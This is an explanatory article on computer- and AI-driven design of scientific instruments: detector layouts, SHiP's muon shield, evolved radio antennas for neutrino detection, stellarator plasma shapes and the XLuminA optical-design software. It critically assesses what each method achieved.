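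**ProtoDUNE** is a large prototype for a neutrino experiment in the United States, and it also uses liquid argon. GRACE again started with 75 sensors, which suggests that it used a default value instead of the real design. It predicted 653 units of signal per MeV, over 300 times the 1.9 that physicists had measured. It again proposed using 100 sensors, and estimated a 33 per cent gain in light by scaling up the earlier result, without simulating the new design.

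Hill and Ryoo argue that these proposals match later upgrades. DarkSide's successor, for instance, will have over 8,200 light-sensor modules. But almost any physicist would expect more sensors to collect more light. The successor also uses a different type of sensor, which GRACE did not propose. The underlying language model may also have learned about the upgrades during training, even though GRACE was not allowed to look them up.

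In the two tests with written requests, all 42 calls to simulation and analysis software ran without failing, but this does not show that the physics was right. Hill and Ryoo say the agent found well-known improvements and no new design principles, and that experts need to check its proposals. GRACE can turn a description into a working simulation, but its errors in the starting designs are too large for its proposed improvements to be reliable.

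### What real experiments have adopted

No running or approved experiment is known to have adopted a detector layout that a program chose. SHiP's muon shield comes closest. According to the 2024 paper on surrogate methods, the experiment had approved construction of a shield designed with Bayesian optimisation, but the team has since redesigned it.

People defined three variants of the new shield: one with as little iron as possible, one that allowed non-magnetic steel in parts of the magnets, and one with a superconducting magnet. Researchers in Zurich and at CERN then used a program to optimise each variant. At the end of 2025 the team chose the version with non-magnetic steel. Other considerations must have influenced this decision, since all three variants stopped enough muons. The program therefore helped determine the dimensions of a shield for an approved experiment, but people chose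 its type.

Nobody has built it yet. The current plan has a first magnet close to the target and five or six others of 200 to 300 tonnes each. In May 2026, Ferrentino, Liebsch and colleagues presented a conceptual design for the first magnet in *Conceptual Electromagnetic Design of a Magnetised Hadron Stopper for the BDF/SHiP Experiment*, but a smaller prototype is still to come. A timetable from Lantwin (2025) puts construction in 2029 and commissioning in 2033.

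The shield also shows how one part of a detector affects the others. It will fill the space between the target and the region where physicists hope to see unknown particles decay. The team therefore plans to put a neutrino detector inside the shield's magnets, at a point that few muons reach. A program that optimised the shield alone could not have balanced the requirements of the shield and the neutrino detector.

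A second project is under way for the Electron–Ion Collider, a planned American accelerator. Its design framework, AID2E, combines surrogates, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, and can produce Pareto fronts for several goals. Earlier work for the same collider used Bayesian optimisation to improve a proposed detector that distinguishes between pions and kaons, two types of hadron.

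The AI software at Fermilab's Mu2e, which some coverage of the *Nature* review used as an example, only tunes settings rather than designing the experiment. Adding a tracking station or moving the calorimeter would be design. Hill and Ryoo make the same distinction between GRACE and an agent at the Advanced Light Source in California that turns written requests into procedures for an existing accelerator.

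Operators can see from the equipment itself whether a new setting helps, and can usually reverse it if it doesn't. But the designers of SHiP's shield have to rely mainly on simulations and cannot easily correct a mistake once a 250-tonne magnet is in place, so it is especially important that their design tolerates errors in the simulation.

Particle physicists want to use AI much more widely in future experiments. In *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics*, Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026) set out a vision for the field in the United States. They want to develop AI methods at facilities such as the upgraded LHC, the neutrino experiment DUNE and the Electron–Ion Collider. In the longer term, they hope to make new experiments "fully AI-native", such as a collider to follow the LHC, a muon collider and IceCube-Gen2, a planned neutrino observatory.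 Lukas Heinrich, who co-wrote the *Nature* review, was among the paper's main contributors.

A muon collider would be a demanding test because muons decay in flight, so the beams would constantly spray the detector with unwanted particles. Designers would have to choose the shielding, the sensors and the software that reconstructs the collisions together. The workshop report *AI Acceleration of Muon Collider R&D* (2026) lists places where AI could plausibly help, including fast surrogate models and automated searches for the best compromises between shielding and reconstruction.

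## Radio antennas for detecting neutrinos

Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, so a detector needs a lot of material to detect even a few. Ultra-high-energy neutrinos are the hardest to detect because so few of them reach Earth. They carry about 10¹⁸ electronvolts, more than 100,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Physicists look for them because they could reveal distant events whose light never reaches us. Physicists use polar ice sheets as the detector material because nobody could build a large enough detector.

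When one of these neutrinos hits an atom in the ice, it sets off a shower of particles that picks up extra electrons. The shower moves faster than light does in ice and emits a cone of radio waves, an effect the physicist Gurgen Askaryan predicted in 1962. Radio waves travel a long way through cold ice, so a few antennas can monitor cubic kilometres of it. The Askaryan Radio Array (ARA), which Bishop (2025) describes, has five stations of antennas in the ice at the South Pole.

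An antenna's shape determines its gain, which is how strongly it responds to waves from each direction. No shape can have high gain in every direction, so a good design is most sensitive in the directions the signals come from. The Earth absorbs most ultra-high-energy neutrinos that approach from far below the horizon. Many of the others come from above and hit the ice below the antennas, so their radio pulses travel upwards to the antennas.

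ARA's antennas also have to fit into holes 15 centimetres wide. The type that GENETIS set out to improve picks up vertically polarised waves. It consists of two cage-like cones, one above the other, and is 13.9 centimetres across. Antennas near the surface can be larger. *Sensitivity studies for the IceCube-Gen2 radio array* (2021) describes a plan to combine high-gain antennas just below the snow surface with slim ones in holes up to 200 metres deep.

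### How GENETIS describes and scores an antenna

GENETIS (Genetically Evolving Neutrino Telescopes) is a project centred on Ohio State University that has used evolutionary algorithms to design antennas since 2017. *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021) presents its first results, for a simple antenna made of two solid-sided cones.

Six numbers, or "genes", describe the shape: the inner radius, length and opening angle of each cone. The gap between the cones is always 3 centimetres. According to *Using Genetic Algorithms to Optimize Antenna Designs for Improved Sensitivity* (Machtay, Rolla and Patton, 2023), each cone could be between 37.5 and 140 centimetres long, with a radius of at most 7.5 centimetres.

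Two simulators produce the score. XFdtd, a commercial program, calculates the antenna's gain in each direction at a range of frequencies. AraSim, ARA's own software, then simulates neutrinos hitting the ice, follows the radio pulses and counts how many neutrinos ARA would detect with that antenna. The score is

score = 4π × V × (neutrinos detected / neutrinos simulated)

V is the volume of simulated ice in cubic kilometres, and 4π stands for all possible directions. A detector that detected every neutrino in one cubic kilometre of ice would score 12.6. ARA scores 4.38 with its existing antenna, equivalent to perfect detection in about a third of a cubic kilometre. The expected number of detections is proportional to the score, so raising the score by 10 per cent would increase it as much as running the experiment for 10 per cent longer.

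Connolly (2024) reports in *Status of GENETIS* that a generation of 50 antennas takes 14 hours to compute, or about 17 minutes per antenna. The scores stop improving after about 35 generations, or 20 days of computing.

The program then creates the next generation. In roulette selection, an antenna's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. In tournament selection, the program picks a few antennas at random, and the one with the highest score becomes a parent. Crossover mixes the genes of two parents, and mutation changes a gene at random. The program can also copy an antenna unchanged or add a completely new one.

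When antennas have similar scores, roulette selection favours the best ones only slightly. An antenna with a score of 5.17 is 12 per cent more likely to become a parent than one with 4.60.

### One antenna and its descendants

In *Multigenerational Narrative draft 2*, an entry in the group's public logbook, Debolt traces an antenna from a later run. The cones in that run could have curved sides, so each had four genes. A cone's radius at a distance x from its inner end is Ax² + Bx + r, where r is the inner radius and A and B set the curve.

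Bicone 17 of generation 38 was an average antenna, ranked 24th. Its longer half had these genes:

- r = 2.32 cm
- length = 79.7 cm
- A = −0.00225
- B = 0.193

This half starts with a radius of 2.3 centimetres, bulges to 6.4 and narrows again to 3.4. The program crossed Bicone 17 with Bicone 11, whose longer half had the same length but a narrow waist. Their shorter halves were identical.

One of their two offspring, Bicone 16 of generation 39, inherited the bulging half. It scored higher than either parent and ranked third. The program then by chance selected it as both parents, which produced two clones in generation 40. One of them, Bicone 22, had the second-best score of the whole run.

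This looks like steady improvement, but the genes in the logbook show that all four antennas have the same shape.

| Generation | Antenna | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Bicone 17 | 4.72 |
| 39 | Bicone 16 | 4.95 |
| 40 | Bicone 23 | 5.01 |
| 40 | Bicone 22 | 5.17 |

The scores differ because AraSim simulates a new random set of neutrinos each time. The scores average 4.96, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The clones had eight offspring between them in generation 41, and all eight scored below 5.17.

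A larger sample reduces this noise but takes longer to compute, as with the simulated muons for SHiP's shield. A larger population also helps the search. In tests with artificial noise, Debolt found that populations of 100 antennas reached a set standard after 8.3 generations on average, compared with 25.4 for populations of 50, or about 830 antennas in total instead of 1,270.

### Neutrinos or gain as the score

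Engineers usually judge an antenna by properties such as its gain. These are proxies for the physicists' goal here, which is to detect more neutrinos. Rolla (2021) wrote in *Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection* that GENETIS was the first project to evolve antennas with a score based on a physics outcome.

*Antenna Array Geometry Optimization Using a Genetic Algorithm* (Skocelas, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical proxy as its score, the average gain in the wanted directions minus the average gain in the unwanted ones. If the wanted directions have ten times the gain of an antenna that responds equally in all directions, and the unwanted ones have the same gain as that antenna, the score is 10 − 1 = 9. This calculation has no random noise and needs no neutrino simulation, but someone has to decide in advance which directions matter.

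The neutrino score makes that decision unnecessary because it weights each direction and frequency by the detectable pulses it contributes. A narrow beam with very high gain would score badly if few pulses arrived within it. However, the score takes more computing time, is noisy, and depends on AraSim's model of the ice and the neutrinos. It also counts only detections, so an antenna gets no credit for helping physicists work out where a neutrino came from.

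In *Using Genetic Algorithms to Evolve Antenna Gain Patterns with Greater Sensitivity* (2023), Reynolds, Rolla and Fahimi suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Their program evolves the gain pattern, described by 12 numbers, instead of the antenna's shape, with the neutrino score as the goal. The result indicates how much any antenna could improve ARA. A second program could then look for a shape that matches the best pattern. This match is a proxy that takes little computation and is derived from the physics. So far their patterns have been the same at all frequencies, unlike those of a real antenna.

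In 2026 the group went back to scoring designs by proxies. In *ECLIPSE*, Foreback, Weiler and colleagues (2026) present general software for evolving scientific hardware and use it to design antennas for simplicity and for high gain in chosen directions. They report that some designs are about as sensitive as they would expect a pair of antennas to be. Skocelas and colleagues arranged nine identical antennas in a grid and evolved the spacing, the angle of the grid and the direction the antennas face. They tested the arrays at a single frequency and left scoring by scientific outcome to future work.

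### A gain of 22 per cent, then 11

The best antenna of the first run appeared in generation 23. Its upper half is 90 centimetres long and almost a cylinder, and its lower half is 45 centimetres long and widens more quickly. The next four antennas were nearly identical to it, so the search had settled on one shape. Unlike ARA's symmetrical antenna, this one is lopsided. In the simulation, the lopsided shape responds more strongly to pulses from below, especially at higher frequencies.

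The new antenna scored about 5.2 ± 0.2, compared with 4.38 for the existing antenna. The December 2021 preprint reported an improvement of 22 per cent, but the final version, published in 2023, reported 11 per cent.

Luck may explain part of the difference. The run produced 1,550 antennas, and the one with the highest score was probably both good and lucky. An 11 per cent improvement corresponds to a score of about 4.86. With an uncertainty of 0.2, some antennas of that quality would score above 5.2 by chance.

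The preprint's comparison also left out a practical loss. When an antenna's resistance differs from that of its cable, some of the signal is reflected. For a 150-ohm antenna and a 50-ohm cable, the reflected share of the power is ((150 − 50) / (150 + 50))², or 25 per cent. The first run used a measure of gain that ignores this loss.

When the researchers included reflection loss, along with a circuit that reduces reflection at one frequency, the best antenna's score fell from 5.25 to 4.00. Four other evolved antennas stayed above 4.38, the score of ARA's antenna without reflection loss. This comparison is unfair to the evolved antennas, and the preprint does not show how large their advantage would be if ARA's score also included the loss.

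### From tuning a shape to choosing one

The GENETIS program worked within a fixed layout. It could make the cones longer, thinner or steeper, but it could not remove one, add a third part or connect them differently. Curved sides allow a much wider range of shapes, but the layout stays the same. The group is extending the same approach to ARA's horizontally polarised antennas and to horn antennas for PUEO, an experiment carried by a balloon over Antarctica.

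A spin-off project called Nebulous searches over the layout as well. *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds antennas from boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres. A mutation can add a shape, delete one along with everything attached to it, replace one, or move one to another side of its neighbour. Each design can have up to seven shapes and must fit into ARA's 15-centimetre hole.

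Nebulous also used the neutrino score. Each evaluation took about five minutes, split across up to 200 parallel processes. The program tested about 10,000 antennas.

To deal with lucky scores, the researchers raised the number of simulated neutrinos from 1.2 million to 3 million after about 6,000 evaluations and rescored the existing antennas. The top scores fell slightly. The program also regularly added new random designs and let them compete mainly with others of a similar age, so that an old design with a lucky score could not take over the population.

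The best antenna scored 5.61 ± 0.1. Rolla and colleagues report that it beats ARA's existing antenna but do not give a percentage. The score cannot be compared directly with the 5.2 from GENETIS because the 2025 run covered different frequencies and included reflection losses.

The program could use seven shapes, but each of the five best antennas had only two. Four were a box joined to a cylinder, and the fifth was two cylinders. Rolla and colleagues note that the search quickly found designs similar to lopsided double cones, the form GENETIS had started from. This suggests that GENETIS lost little by fixing the form, but the rules of the search also favoured this result. Every design had to start with one shape on each side of the electrical connection, and a narrow hole leaves little room for anything else.

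### No evolved antenna in the ice

In 2021 the GENETIS team planned to 3D-print a prototype of its best antenna and compare laboratory measurements with the simulation. The team would put an evolved antenna in the ice only if the design doubled the sensitivity of the existing one. In September 2024 Connolly said the group was building a prototype. But in a logbook entry of 2 June 2025, team member Jacob Weiler wrote that they were "almost" ready to start construction.

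The design in that entry has curved sides and is about 60 centimetres long, with plastic shells wrapped in copper foil. Assembling the evolved shape required adding screws, supports and a cable. In early simulations, the supports or the cable seemed to short-circuit the two halves. Weiler needed 28 attempts to get a reasonable result.

He then ran AraSim with more neutrinos for both the evolved shape and the version for construction, and both performed worse than ARA's existing antenna. According to his notes, the design probably came from an antenna that had scored 5.10 during its evolution, so its original score may have been lucky. The notes are informal and omit the size of the shortfall, but they cast doubt on whether the antenna chosen for construction is an improvement.

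No one has published measurements of an evolved neutrino antenna, but *AAFIYA* (2026) compares simulations of an existing ARA antenna with measurements from a shielded chamber at the University of Kansas.

Better antennas could still help experiments that are under construction. *Antenna design studies for the Radio Neutrino Observatory in Greenland (RNO-G)* (Lagunas Gualda, May 2026) reported that 8 of the observatory's 35 planned stations were in place.

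## Fusion reactors

Press coverage of the *Nature* review, such as the article on KopalniaWiedzy.pl, mentions fusion reactors without describing a design program. The clearest design problem in this field is designing a stellarator, a reactor whose magnetic field is too complicated to work out by hand. Physicists have used computers for decades to search for stellarator shapes, so new AI methods mainly compete with older software.

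### Why a stellarator's shape needs a computer

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which no solid container could hold. In magnetic confinement, coils around a ring-shaped chamber produce a magnetic field, and the particles spiral along the field lines instead of hitting the wall.

A plain ring of magnetic coils loses its plasma quickly because the field is stronger near the hole in the middle, which makes the particles drift up or down. If the field lines also wind around the tube of plasma, each particle passes through the upper and lower halves in turn, and its drifts largely cancel.

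A tokamak, the other main type of reactor, gets much of this twist from a large electric current in the plasma, which can become unstable. A stellarator gets it from specially shaped coils and needs no large current.

A stellarator's disadvantage is that its field strength varies along the ring. Some particles become trapped between two regions of strong field and bounce back and forth in one part of the ring, so their drifts no longer cancel. Stellarators without an optimised field often lose the fast particles that fusion produces before they can heat the plasma (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, *ConStellaration*, 2025).

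Designers reduce the losses by looking for special fields. In a quasi-isodynamic field, the inward and outward drifts of each trapped particle average to zero. In a quasisymmetric field, the field's strength follows a simple symmetric pattern even though the plasma's shape does not. No general formula gives the shape that produces a good field and meets all the other requirements, so designers have to find it by searching.

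### The plasma surface as a sum of waves

The search usually begins with the outer surface of the plasma. The angle φ gives a position around the ring, and θ gives a position around the tube. For each pair of angles, two sums give the distance R from the centre of the ring and the height Z:

R = Σ Rₘₙ cos(mθ − nNφ)

Z = Σ Zₘₙ sin(mθ − nNφ)

N is the number of identical sections in the ring, and m and n are the numbers of waves around the tube and along each section, respectively. The program adjusts the coefficients Rₘₙ and Zₘₙ.

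A surface with only a few waves shows how this works, with lengths in metres:

R = 1 + 0.10 cos θ + 0.03 cos(θ − Nφ)

Z = 0.10 sin θ − 0.03 sin(θ − Nφ)

At φ = 0, the tube's cross-section is an oval 0.26 metres wide and 0.14 metres high. Halfway through a section, the second wave has changed sign, so the oval's width and height have swapped. The oval therefore turns as it goes around the ring. Cadena and colleagues started their benchmark searches from rotating ovals of this kind. With up to four waves in each direction, their full description has 80 adjustable coefficients.

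This is parameter tuning, because people fix the number of sections and the form of the equations, but the coefficients allow very different shapes. Two surfaces can twist the field lines by almost the same amount even though one plasma's centre line is nearly flat and the other's winds like a corkscrew.

### The simulator, the score and the limits

The standard simulator, VMEC, dates from 1983. It calculates the equilibrium, the state in which magnetic forces balance the pressure of the plasma. *Diffusion for Fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one calculation takes 5 to 10 seconds on parallel hardware. A newer simulator, DESC, is differentiable.

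Other software then derives a set of measures from the field. The hardest of the three design tasks in *ConStellaration* uses seven.

| Measure | What it describes | Use in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry error | Deviation from a perfect quasi-isodynamic field | Upper limit |
| Rotational transform | Turns of a field line around the tube per trip around the ring | Lower limit |
| Mirror ratio | Variation in field strength on the plasma surface | Upper limit |
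| Magnetic well | A simple indicator of stability | Must not be negative |
| Turbulence measure | A geometric estimate of how strongly turbulence would carry heat away | Upper limit |
| Aspect ratio | Radius of the ring divided by radius of the tube | Part of the score; lower is better |
| Coil simplicity | Distance over which the field changes substantially | Part of the score; higher is better |

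The mirror ratio is the difference between the strongest and weakest field divided by their sum. If the field varies between 0.8 and 1.2 tesla, the ratio is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2.

Several of these measures are proxies. The symmetry error, for example, stands in for the particle losses that designers want to reduce.

Simple coils matter because a power plant needs space between the plasma and the coils for the inner wall, radiation shielding and a layer that produces tritium fuel. If the field changes over short distances, the coils have to be close to the plasma and sharply bent. Wendelstein 7-X, a large stellarator in Germany, needed coils accurate to within millimetres. Cadena and colleagues also cite NCSX, an American stellarator cancelled during construction, as an example of the cost and delays that complicated parts can cause.

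Designers usually optimise the plasma surface first and design the coils afterwards, so a good surface may need coils that nobody can make. The coil-simplicity measure reduces this risk but does not replace coil design.

### What conventional optimisation can do

Designers used numerical optimisation long before the current interest in AI. A conventional optimiser starts almost from scratch for each new set of requirements.

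Cadena and colleagues tested three conventional optimisers on the two simpler tasks. Only one found shapes that met the limits, taking 18 hours for a purely geometric problem and 34 hours for a quasi-isodynamic stellarator with simple coils. The comparison was uneven because this optimiser ran on 96 virtual processors and the others on 4.

The successful optimiser also tackled the hardest task, in which the goals of a compact plasma and simple coils compete. At an aspect ratio of about 8, its best design had a coil-simplicity value of 5.6. At a ratio of about 12, the value rose to 11.1, but the ring was much thinner for its size. When the researchers asked for an aspect ratio of 6, the optimiser missed one of the limits by about 10 per cent.

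Conventional methods are still improving. *Efficient Single-Stage Stellarator Optimization via a Modified Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2026) describes a single-stage method, which optimises the plasma and 32 coils together. In simulation, it consistently found better trade-offs between field accuracy and coil spacing than a standard single-stage method.

### Generating new shapes

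Generative models, which particle physicists use to imitate slow simulations, can also learn from existing designs and produce new ones with requested properties. *Generative modeling for fusion* (2026) explains that training requires computation up front, but each new design then takes less computation than another optimisation. The training designs usually come from conventional optimisers, so machine learning builds on their results.

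Padidar and colleagues trained a diffusion model on QUASR, a database of more than 300,000 optimised quasisymmetric stellarators. Each training example consisted of 661 coefficients and four properties, including the aspect ratio and the average twist of the field lines. To test whether the model could do more than reproduce its examples, they also asked it for designs with eight combinations of properties missing from the database.

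The target was a deviation from quasisymmetry of less than 1 per cent. The shapes generated for the new combinations deviated by less than 10 per cent, and some met the target. Those generated for combinations in the database were close to the target but somewhat worse than the original designs.

These results exclude the 57 per cent of shapes generated from familiar combinations for which VMEC could not find a solution. VMEC also could not solve 41 per cent of the training designs, because it often fails on strongly shaped surfaces. A shape that it cannot solve is therefore not necessarily bad.

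*ConStellaration* provides a similar collection of about 158,000 approximately quasi-isodynamic shapes. Only 41 met a relaxed version of the limits for the geometric task, and 52 met the relaxed limits for the simple-coil task. Even so, Cadena and colleagues trained a model that proposed more shapes, and calculations with VMEC++, a newer version of VMEC, confirmed that some of these met the relaxed limits.

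### Filling the gaps between good designs

The newest result on this benchmark comes from *CHORD* (Cadena and Merlo, 2026). Both researchers work at Proxima Fusion, the Munich company behind *ConStellaration*. They wanted to find new compromises between existing designs without rerunning the optimiser.

The obvious method, averaging the coefficients of two good designs, often produces a design that breaks the limits. Similarly, the point halfway between two places on opposite shores of a lake is in the water.

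CHORD uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses each shape into a short code and the other turns codes back into shapes. During training, the program picks two good designs and generates shapes from points on the straight line between their codes. A surrogate model predicts the properties of these shapes, and the training score gets worse if the properties break the limits. The autoencoder therefore learns to arrange its codes so that the path between two good designs passes through other good designs.

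The program makes a second correction when the model generates a shape, because the user's request may combine properties that no shape near that code can have. It predicts the shape's actual properties, uses these as the new request and generates the shape again. It does this five times.

The training data came from 204 conventional optimisation runs, which tested 5.09 million shapes and used about 73,000 processor-hours. About a million of the shapes met limits on the twist, the mirror ratio and the magnetic well. The researchers used 100,000 of these to train and test the autoencoders. Training one took about half an hour on a graphics processor.

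They then chose 30 pairs of designs. In each pair, one plasma had a nearly flat centre line and the other a strongly twisted one. VMEC checked shapes from the middle of each path:

| Method | Shapes that met the limits |
|---|---|
| Averaging the coefficients | 28% |
| Autoencoder without the two corrections | 50% |
| CHORD | Up to 81% |

In a separate test on the hardest *ConStellaration* task, Cadena and Merlo used related models to fill gaps between the results of five optimisation runs. They left out the second correction for this test. A quick check removed the weaker candidates, and 93 per cent of the remaining 1,200 passed the benchmark's precise simulation. The largest gap in aspect ratio between neighbouring designs on the Pareto front shrank from 1.25 to 0.51.

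This gives designers more choice, for example if they need a machine that is slightly more compact than one run's design but has simpler coils than another's. The overall score for the set of designs improved only modestly, and Cadena and Merlo present better coverage as the main benefit.

*Data-Driven Generation of Compact Quasi-Isodynamic Stellarators* (2026) also has a limited aim. It offers generated shapes as starting points for precise optimisation, to be followed by checks on particle confinement and coils.

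### An agent that directs the optimiser

Language models can also take over decisions that specialists often make during optimisation, such as whether to stop the optimiser, change the importance of one goal, allow more waves in the surface or return to an earlier shape. In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026) gave these decisions to an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. DESC still calculated the changes to the surface, and fixed rules determined whether a design was acceptable.

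The team started with 23 shapes derived from QUASR, of which five met all the requirements. In each of eight rounds, the agent proposed four optimisations and chose which result to continue with. At the end, 19 of the 23 designs were acceptable, and the median symmetry error had fallen from 2.39 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴.

The starting shapes were a weak baseline. They came from a database of fields without plasma pressure, and the team added pressure before the agent began. The median starting shape already met the symmetry requirement but had bends almost twice as sharp as the rules allowed, so much of the agent's success probably came from smoothing the surface. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the agent's decisions with a specialist's, and they call the work a proof of concept.

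*AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026) describes a more flexible agent based on OpenAI's Codex. The agent can edit the optimisation code itself as it searches for stellarator shapes with less turbulence.

### Controlling a plasma is a different task

Some AI systems in fusion research operate existing machines but don't design anything. One of them is PACMAN (Prediction and Control using Machine Learning), which Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory developed. Nuclear News reported on it in *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), published in the same month as the *Nature* review.

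*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), by Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, describes five experiments with PACMAN on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In one, a model took 0.6 milliseconds to estimate the risk of a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the plasma's magnetic surfaces. When the risk rose above 10 per cent, the system began redirecting microwave beams to prevent the instability.

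PACMAN can change the heating, the gas supply and the currents in some coils while the plasma is running. It cannot move a coil or change the shape of the chamber.

### Comparison with human designs

Wendelstein 7-X, which started operating in 2015, is the best evidence that a computer search can improve a fusion machine. Its designers optimised the magnetic field numerically, and experiments have confirmed the benefits of an approximately quasi-isodynamic field. This is a major success for AI if the term covers any program that searches for a design, but the optimisation was conventional and predates the methods that now attract attention.

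The evidence for machine learning is much weaker. Studies have compared it with conventional optimisers, earlier learned models or unfinished designs, and none shows that it can design a better reactor than specialists can with their usual software. The tests also cover only the plasma surface, not the design of the coils. Nobody has built a stellarator from one of these shapes, and there is no known plan to do so.

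## Optical and electron microscopes

Programs for stellarators adjust a shape whose general form people have fixed. XLuminA, a program for optical microscopes, also chooses the layout. *Automated discovery of experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy with XLuminA* (Rodríguez, Arlt, Krenn and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which looks for ways to concentrate light into very small spots. All the results come from simulations.

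### The diffraction limit

Light is a wave, so even a perfect lens spreads it over a small area instead of focusing it to a point. The smallest spot has a width of about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For green light with a wavelength of 532 nanometres and a lens with an NA of 1.1, d is about 240 nanometres, and an ordinary microscope blurs details closer together than this.

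Super-resolution microscopes can resolve details smaller than the diffraction limit. Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed one such method, STED (stimulated emission depletion), in 1994. Biologists label the sample with fluorescent molecules, and a laser beam makes the molecules in a small spot glow. A second, doughnut-shaped beam covers the edge of the spot and forces the molecules there to release their energy as light of a different colour, which a filter removes. Only the molecules in the doughnut's hole still glow normally. Diffraction limits how tightly each beam can be focused, but the glowing area can be much smaller. The microscope moves this area across the sample to build an image point by point.

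XLuminA does not simulate the individual molecules. Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues (2023), in *XLuminA*, the preprint of the same work, give the formula that stands in for them:

I_eff = I_ex × [1 − β(1 − e^(−I_dep/I_ex))]

I_ex is the brightness of the first beam at a given point, I_dep is the brightness of the doughnut beam, and I_eff is the glow that remains. The efficiency β can range from 0 to 1 and was set to 1 in the searches. In the middle of the doughnut, I_dep is zero and all the glow remains. Where the doughnut beam is half as bright as the first beam, 61 per cent of the glow remains, and where it is one and a half times as bright, 22 per cent remains.

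### A faster simulator

XLuminA's simulator calculates how light spreads and how each component changes it. The most flexible component is the spatial light modulator, a screen whose pixels each delay the light by an adjustable amount. With the right pattern of delays, it can replace a lens or give a beam the spiral twist that produces a doughnut-shaped beam.

Parts of XLuminA's simulator are based on Diffractio, an older open-source program. At high resolution, XLuminA runs a single simulation about twice as fast as Diffractio on an ordinary processor and 64 to 80 times as fast on a graphics processor. It is also differentiable, which matters more for a search, because even a modulator with 250 × 250 pixels has 62,500 settings.

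In the preprint's test, the software had to find the pattern that gives a beam a spiral twist. This took about 12 hours with Diffractio, 53 seconds with XLuminA on an ordinary processor and 0.24 seconds on a graphics processor. Press coverage such as analytica-world's *10,000 times faster than traditional methods* rounded the speedup to a factor of 10,000. The published paper gives a factor of 21,000, while the times in the preprint imply almost 190,000. All these figures combine a better way of calculating slopes with a different optimiser and faster hardware. On an ordinary processor, the speedup was about 840-fold.

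### The virtual optical table

Like the search for gravitational-wave detectors, XLuminA starts with an oversized setup and uses gradient descent to switch off unneeded parts. The full virtual table has six lasers, nine beam splitters in a three-by-three grid, 48 modulators, 24 wave plates (which change the light's polarisation) and six detectors.

Rodríguez and colleagues counted the possible layouts by letting each beam splitter transmit, reflect or do both, and each modulator and wave plate be on or off. They give the total as 2 × 10²⁰, but their formula, 3⁹ × 2⁴⁸ × 2²⁴, comes to about 9 × 10²⁵. The main searches used smaller tables. The new design came from a table with six modulators and three wave plates, which allows 3⁹ × 2⁶ × 2³, or about 10 million, layouts. Each modulator had 824 × 824 pixels, so there were also about 4 million settings to adjust.

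The score, which the program tries to make as low as possible, is

loss = A / I

The loss is A/I, where A is the number of camera pixels brighter than a threshold, such as half the maximum, and I is their total brightness. If 32 units of light fall evenly on four pixels, the loss is 4/32 = 0.125, and if they fall on two, it is 0.0625. The loss is the inverse of the average brightness of the pixels above the threshold, so a smaller spot lowers it only indirectly, by concentrating the light on fewer pixels and making them brighter. The program calculates the loss at all six detectors and improves the design mainly for the best one.

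### Three known techniques

Rodríguez and colleagues first gave XLuminA three tasks that people had already solved. The times in the table are for one graphics processor.

| Technique | What the program could adjust | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lens magnifier | Two modulators and three distances | 2.4 hours | Correct twofold magnification |
| STED, ready-made masks | 25 settings, including nine beam splitters | 35 minutes | Doughnut beam made with the usual spiral mask |
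| STED, free patterns | About 4 million settings | 1.3 hours | Performance similar to standard STED |
| Sharp focus, ready-made masks | 25 settings, including nine beam splitters | 1 hour | Spot close to the known size |
| Sharp focus, free patterns | About 6.2 million settings | 35 minutes | Spot larger than the known one |

For the magnifier, XLuminA learned from 18,000 pairs of input and desired output images. In the textbook arrangement, the distance between the two lenses equals the sum of the two outer distances. XLuminA's outer distances were 10.1 and 7.5 centimetres, but its lenses were only 5.5 centimetres apart. This different arrangement also magnified images that were not among the examples.

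Ralf Dorn, Susanne Quabis and Gerd Leuchs demonstrated the sharp focus in a 2003 experiment. According to Physics World's *Scientists bring light to sharpest focus*, their spot had an area of 0.06 square micrometres, about half the previous record. A circle of that area is about 280 nanometres across. They used a radially polarised beam, in which the electric field points outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel. When a strong lens focuses this beam, the sideways parts of the field cancel at the centre, leaving a very narrow region where the field points along the beam.

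Both of XLuminA's versions lacked the faint side lobes that surround the spot in the original design and can spoil an image.

### What finding a known technique can test

Searching for a known technique tests a design program because people can check the answer. Success shows that the simulator includes the necessary physics, that the score rewards the technique and that the optimiser can reach it. When a program searches for something new and finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. Testing with a known technique can also reveal weaknesses, as in one STED search where some solutions had noisy patterns that failed to form a doughnut.

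But rediscovering a technique is easier than inventing it, because people choose the ingredients with the answer in mind. In the first STED search on the virtual table, one of the four ready-made masks already had the spiral pattern that STED microscopes use. In the second, the program had to find its own patterns, but the researchers supplied lasers of two colours and the formula by which one beam suppresses the glow caused by the other. That formula contains Hell and Wichmann's central idea, which left XLuminA to work out how to shape and combine the beams. A harder test would be to simulate the molecules themselves and see whether a program found that it could suppress their glow.

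A rediscovery is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for unfamiliar designs. Microscopists know from decades of use that STED works in practice, but a new design may depend on effects that the simulator leaves out.

### A design that combines two techniques

For its last search, the team kept the table from the second STED task and changed the score. The earlier score counted only the part of the light's field that points across the beam. The new one also counted the part that points along it, which the 2003 experiment had used. After 3.8 hours, XLuminA had found a design that combines both ideas by focusing the first beam more sharply and surrounding it with a doughnut beam. Rodríguez and colleagues knew of no earlier description of this combination.

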